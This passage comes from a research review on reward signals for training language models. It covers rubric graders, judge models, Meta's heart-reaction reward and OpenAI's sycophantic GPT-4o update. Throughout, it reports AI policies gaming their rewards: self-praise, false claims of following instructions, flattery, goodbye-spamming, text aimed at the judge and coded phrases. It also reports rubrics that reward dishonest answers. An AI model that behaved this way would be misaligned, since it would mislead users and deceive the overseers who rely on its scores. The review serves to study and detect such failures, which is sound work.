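No people compared the trained and untrained models' answers. Medical and science experts checked only how well the panel members applied individual criteria to other models' answers. The effect was also much weaker on HealthBench, whose physician-written rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on avoiding errors and unwanted content. Excluding ties, the judges without rubrics preferred the untrained model on 57% of HealthBench prompts, and the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. Each training run used a single random seed. Blind comparisons by physicians would be a better test.

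Even if the rubric-free judges were right about these answers, they might not make a better reward. They had the advantage that the policy had never trained against them. The policies trained by Liu and colleagues show what can happen when such a judge is used as the reward.

### Rubrics for questions that have no answer

A rubric can also reward a false conclusion directly. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collects 169 tasks in which the supplied evidence does not support the conclusion the question demands. In one, the user insists on a single percentage for how likely ivermectin is to prevent COVID-19, but the evidence includes no trials of ivermectin for this use. One criterion in a rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full marks for "0.0%", as if a lack of trials proved a lack of effect. A dishonest answer that gave this figure scored 100, while an honest one that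 explained the problem scored 36.

For each task, a model wrote a rubric from the question and the evidence. Claude Opus 5 then read the rubric and wrote an answer meant to score as high as possible. A smaller model graded this answer and an honest one. The rubric failed if Claude's answer scored at least as high as the honest one and a further check found that Claude's answer broke the task's honesty rules. On 150 tasks, the failure rate ranged from 8% for rubrics by Claude Opus 5 to 26% for those by GPT-5.4-mini.

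These rates depend heavily on the model that checks for dishonesty. Qin and colleagues changed only this checker for a fixed set of 45 rubrics, attacking answers and grades. The failure rate was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5, 75.6% with GPT-5.6 and 66.7% with a Gemini model. The 45 tasks were especially hard, since at least two of three earlier rubric writers had failed on each. Telling the rubric writers to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered three models' failure rates on these tasks, but only to between 22% and 49%. Rubrics based on the rules for honesty never failed, so a good rubric was possible.

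No policy was trained on these rubrics. The attacker could read the rubric, which a policy normally can't, but it wrote only one answer, whereas a policy would try thousands during training. The rates therefore do not predict how often a policy would learn to give dishonest answers.

### When training tolerates grading errors

Other experiments suggest that training can work well with imperfect graders. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial prompts with rubrics and compared 12 graders. Training with Gemma 4 26B as the grader achieved 95% of the best available improvement, and grading cost 98.8% less than with the leading models used for the final evaluation.

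A grader's agreement with those leading models only roughly predicted how well it would train a policy. On hard HealthBench prompts, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3-8B agreed with them about equally well (F1 of roughly 0.76). The Qwen3-8B policy improved with Gemma as its grader, but fell below its starting score with Qwen3-8B as its grader.

The kind of error a grader makes also affects what the policy learns. Suppose plain answers meet a criterion 60% of the time and self-praising answers meet it 50% of the time. A grader that reverses 20% of its verdicts at random credits 56% of plain answers and 50% of self-praising ones. Plain answers still earn more, so training moves in the right direction, but more slowly. A second grader is always right about plain answers but credits 40% of the self-praising answers that fail. It therefore credits 60% of plain answers and 70% of self-praising ones. If half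 of the answers contain self-praise, this grader is wrong only 10% of the time, half as often as the first, but it trains the policy to praise itself.

Gao and colleagues make a similar argument for scores. If a score is the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with a mean of zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \text{score} = s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

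With equal variances, an answer that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2, and one that scores 6 has an expected quality of 3. Noise of this kind exaggerates progress but never makes quality fall as the score rises. The falls in quality that Gao and colleagues observed must have another cause, such as errors that depend on the answer's content.

This helps to reconcile the two sets of results. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini erred mostly by giving credit wrongly. On science prompts, it wrongly credited 19.8% of criteria and wrongly denied 4.4%. By contrast, Plesner and colleagues cite an earlier programming experiment in which random errors in up to 20% of test results, in both directions, lowered performance by only about one point.

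The runs by Plesner and colleagues were also short, at about 100 steps. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini, on batches of similar size, began to decline on HealthBench only after step 200. The final evaluation also used rubrics, so it could not have detected a policy that met more criteria while writing worse answers overall. Plesner and colleagues did not test specifically for exploitable biases. Their results support using a cheap grader for a short run, but not using one unchecked for a long run.

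### Signs of exploitation

The table compares the scorers, including those from earlier sections. Some exploits appeared in training, while others are only possibilities suggested by how the reward works.

| Scorer | What an exploit looks like | How developers can notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Preference reward model | Longer or more flattering answers | New human comparisons get worse as the reward rises |
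| Judge without aids | Convincing mistakes, self-praise or text aimed at the judge | Include some questions with known answers, and have people read samples |
| Judge with a reference | Near-empty answers that the judge accepts | Measure how often the judge accepts them and how often the policy writes them |
| Word overlap or keywords | The expected words in a false or padded answer | Check facts and track length |
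| Rubric with a weak grader | Answers that touch on a criterion without meeting it | Have stronger models regrade newly credited criteria |
| Rubric with a strong grader | Long answers that include everything, with more false claims | Compare whole answers with the starting model's, and count false claims |
| Backward inference | Answers that restate the prompt (FLIP's 400-step run showed no increase) | Count copied and paraphrased prompts |
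| Confidence or self-agreement | Repetitive or very short text, or one answer to everything | Track variety, length and accuracy on known answers |
| Peer prediction | Shared phrases or codes that help predict other answers | Test on known answers and use separately trained participants |

### Changing the rubric during training

If a rubric leaves out important faults, developers can add them as they appear. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model that writes video scripts. GPT-5.4 compares the scripts in a GRPO group, replaces some of the criteria on which they all get full marks, and keeps the rest. For example, once every script includes the requested characters, the criterion for including them might be replaced by one that deducts marks when a scene contradicts an earlier one. The judge applies the new criteria to the same scripts before the policy learns from them.

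The researchers tried replacements that reward a desired quality, replacements that penalise a flaw seen in the current scripts, and a mixture. The table gives average scores over three types of video:

| Rubric for each prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 71.98 |
| Replacements reward desired qualities | 73.96 |
| Mixed replacements | 74.63 |
| Replacements penalise observed flaws | 75.80 |

GPT-5.4 both wrote the replacements and graded the final scripts, so its grades are less independent evidence than the blind human preferences, which also favoured the flaw-based version. However, two earlier methods for revising rubrics, adapted to the same task, scored below the fixed rubrics they were compared with.

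Penalties for flaws would also correct some of the imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues found in rubrics. Scale AI had to guess before training what might go wrong when it wrote its pitfall criteria, which made no difference to the HealthBench score. The new criteria in *RARE* instead target flaws in the policy's current outputs.

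## Evidence from deployed models and developers' reports

Developers usually train a released model on more than one reward, combining exact checks with reward models and judges. They publish only part of the training method. Their reports can show which scorers companies trust enough to use, but seldom how much each one contributes.

### Rewards that developers report using

*From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes a typical recipe in which the model trains on its own new answers over many rounds, and a reward model or a judge scores the answers in each round. Rezaei and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that reinforcement learning with rubrics was becoming the default for open-ended tasks. Shan and Shao find rubric-like criteria in the recipes for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, all Chinese models with downloadable weights, but note that developers often document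 these practices only in part.

Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, has described its method in unusual detail. Kimi K2 (2025) judged its own writing by generating several answers to an open-ended prompt and comparing them in pairs against three sets of criteria. The core criteria, which were the same for every prompt, covered clarity, natural conversation and an objective tone. The second set consisted of rubrics that Moonshot's staff wrote for particular kinds of instruction. The third set, meant to prevent reward hacking, barred answers from opening with praise for the user or the question and from explaining why they were good. The second rule would catch a policy that had learned to end every answer with "This meets every requirement". For prompts with explicit instructions, Moonshot added a separate check for answers that falsely claimed to have followed them, a fault that Liu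 and Wang also found in one of their trained policies.

Moonshot made some of K2's judging criteria mandatory and let the model weigh the rest against its own preferences, so this judge falls between one with a rubric and one without. It also relied on human preferences, because Moonshot had first used preference data to train K2 as a judge. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot kept updating the judge with results from problems that have checkable answers, hoping this would also improve its more subjective judgements.

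Moonshot warns that the criteria may make the model overconfident. The criteria discourage disclaimers and hedging, and favour a single clear recommendation. A reply that expresses uncertainty about a patient's medicines could therefore lose to a confident but wrong one.

In July 2025, K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open models on a public leaderboard where users vote without knowing which model wrote which answer. Those votes avoid the biases of model judges, but they cannot show what the self-judging added, because they compare finished models that differ in size, data and every stage of training.

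*Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) extends the approach to agents that write code, search the web or produce documents. A program first checks whatever it can, and a generative reward model (a language model used as a judge) then scores qualities such as helpfulness, level of detail and appearance. Moonshot says it uses a judge because fixed rules can't easily express such gradations. The judge applies several rubrics so that the model being trained cannot overfit to one. This may help less than it seems to, because a judge can have the same blind spots under every rubric, just as the three models on Zhou's panel shared blind spots.

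### Costs and combined changes

Judging is the main computational burden of using rubrics at this scale. *PaperGym* (2026), which trains models to write research plans, describes the several judge calls needed for each sampled answer as a bottleneck. Lambert's example of this scale is Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model whose reinforcement learning took four weeks and more than 100 million sampled attempts. If a judge had to check ten criteria separately for each attempt, a run of that size would need a billion calls. *PaperGym* reduces the number of calls by starting with self-distillation from a teacher that can read the rubric and using the judge only in a later GRPO stage. Because the teacher can leak the rubric's contents to the student, the method keeps teacher-only information separate.

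Newer training pipelines also make it harder to trace a model's behaviour to one reward. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialists with GRPO, each on the prompts and rewards for its own domain. DeepSeek then replaced its former stage of mixed reinforcement learning with distillation, in which the final model learns from other models' probabilities for the words in its own answers. According to Lambert, Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models use a similar method. A flaw that a writing specialist learns from its reward might survive distillation or disappear, and tests of the final model would not show which had happened.

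A large improvement may have several causes. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports a roughly 2.5-fold gain in scaling efficiency over K2 and attributes it to combined changes in architecture, training and data.

Developers also have little reason to publish rewards that they tried and dropped. The rewards described here do not include backward inference, confidence rewards or peer prediction. Their absence is weak evidence against these methods, because companies may have found that they work badly, never tried them, or used them without reporting it.

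### Training on users' heart reactions

Meta has published a rare controlled experiment on live users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would add a heart to a reply. The model takes the conversation and the reply as input, with no reference or rubric. Users give hearts to only about 0.1% of replies, so the researchers raised the share to 10% in their million training examples.

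They chose hearts partly because people who give them tend to keep using the chatbot. Users whose share of first-day replies with hearts was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, and someone who already likes the chatbot may both give hearts and come back.

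The reward model also predicted how users would react to new models. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. But none of those versions had trained directly on hearts, and a scorer can lose its accuracy once a policy trains against it.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness reward model and 0.3 to a safety reward model, and differed only in the weight on hearts. The researchers randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

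| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The largest gain is about 280 more hearts per million replies, from a baseline of roughly 1,000. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person may send many.

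The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The version with the larger weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user typing gibberish.

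Saying "bye" more often was the most visible exploit, but it explains little of the gain. If replies with "bye" get twice as many hearts, using the word more often would have raised the rate by only about 2%. Most of the 28% must have come from other changes, probably the warmer tone, so a developer who counted only goodbyes would have missed most of the reward's effect on the model.

The heart reward also tended to give lower scores to justified refusals, since users seldom give hearts to refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. Safety scores still fell in both versions trained with the heart reward.

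These results fit the laboratory finding that optimizing harder for an imperfect reward eventually damages other qualities. Such optimization often makes replies longer too, but here their average length changed by no more than 2%, because the researchers had made sure that the reward model had little preference for length. Developers can evidently remove a bias they know about, but the policy may then exploit another.

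The trial measured hearts, not whether people got better advice or kept using the chatbot. It also had no version trained with a rubric or references, so it does not show whether either would have prevented the damage. Han and colleagues suggest that future work count the heart reward only when the helpfulness score is high, instead of adding the two.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI knew something was wrong. Staff changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

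OpenAI published two explanations within a week. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that this reward, together with changes to memory and fresher data, had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

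A reward can lose influence in this way even if it doesn't change. OpenAI did not publish its weights, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the primary reward gives an honest answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while a feedback reward gives them 0.4 and 0.8. With a weight of 0.3, the feedback reward adds 0.12 to the honest answer and 0.24 to the flattering one, so the honest answer still scores higher, 0.82 to 0.74. If a second change adds the same amounts again, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.98 to 0.94. Each change would look harmless when tested alone, and OpenAI said that the individual changes had looked beneficial.

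The results of OpenAI's offline tests, which covered areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, generally looked good. None of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The company also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such trials measure thumbs ratings, choices between answers and patterns of use, so this one partly repeated the signal that the model had trained on. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would probably do well in it.

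Some of the expert testers who tried the model before release said that it felt slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over these impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. Liu and colleagues likewise discovered their policy's refusal trick only by reading its answers.

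After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. Problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release even if testers' impressions were the only evidence and the user trials looked good. OpenAI also planned to let volunteers test models early and promised to announce even subtle updates. It said it would change how it used feedback, to favour users' long-term satisfaction, but it did not say in either account that it had stopped using thumbs ratings as a reward.

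### How far the feedback reward was to blame

OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have played a part. The rollback removed all the changes at once, so the model's recovery does not show which of them mattered. The change to the system prompt does not show this either, since an instruction can suppress flattery whatever caused it. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

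It is also unclear how much the new reward changed. In its first account, OpenAI says it already used thumbs ratings to teach its models. Training the same update without the added reward and comparing the two models would test the reward's effect, but neither account includes such a comparison.

Meta's experiment varied only the weight on user approval, and a higher weight made the replies warmer and less helpful, which makes the explanation more plausible. But Meta measured a cheerful tone, which is less serious than endorsing a user's mistaken beliefs. Hearts also record only approval, while thumbs ratings include complaints. The feedback reward probably contributed to GPT-4o's flattery, but the published facts do not show that it would have caused the problem alone.

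They show even less about whether a reference or rubric would have prevented it. OpenAI does not say how its primary reward, which had restrained the flattery, worked. If it was an ordinary preference reward model, it also used neither a reference nor a rubric. OpenAI did have a written standard explicitly discouraging sycophancy in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, but no release test checked the update against that standard.
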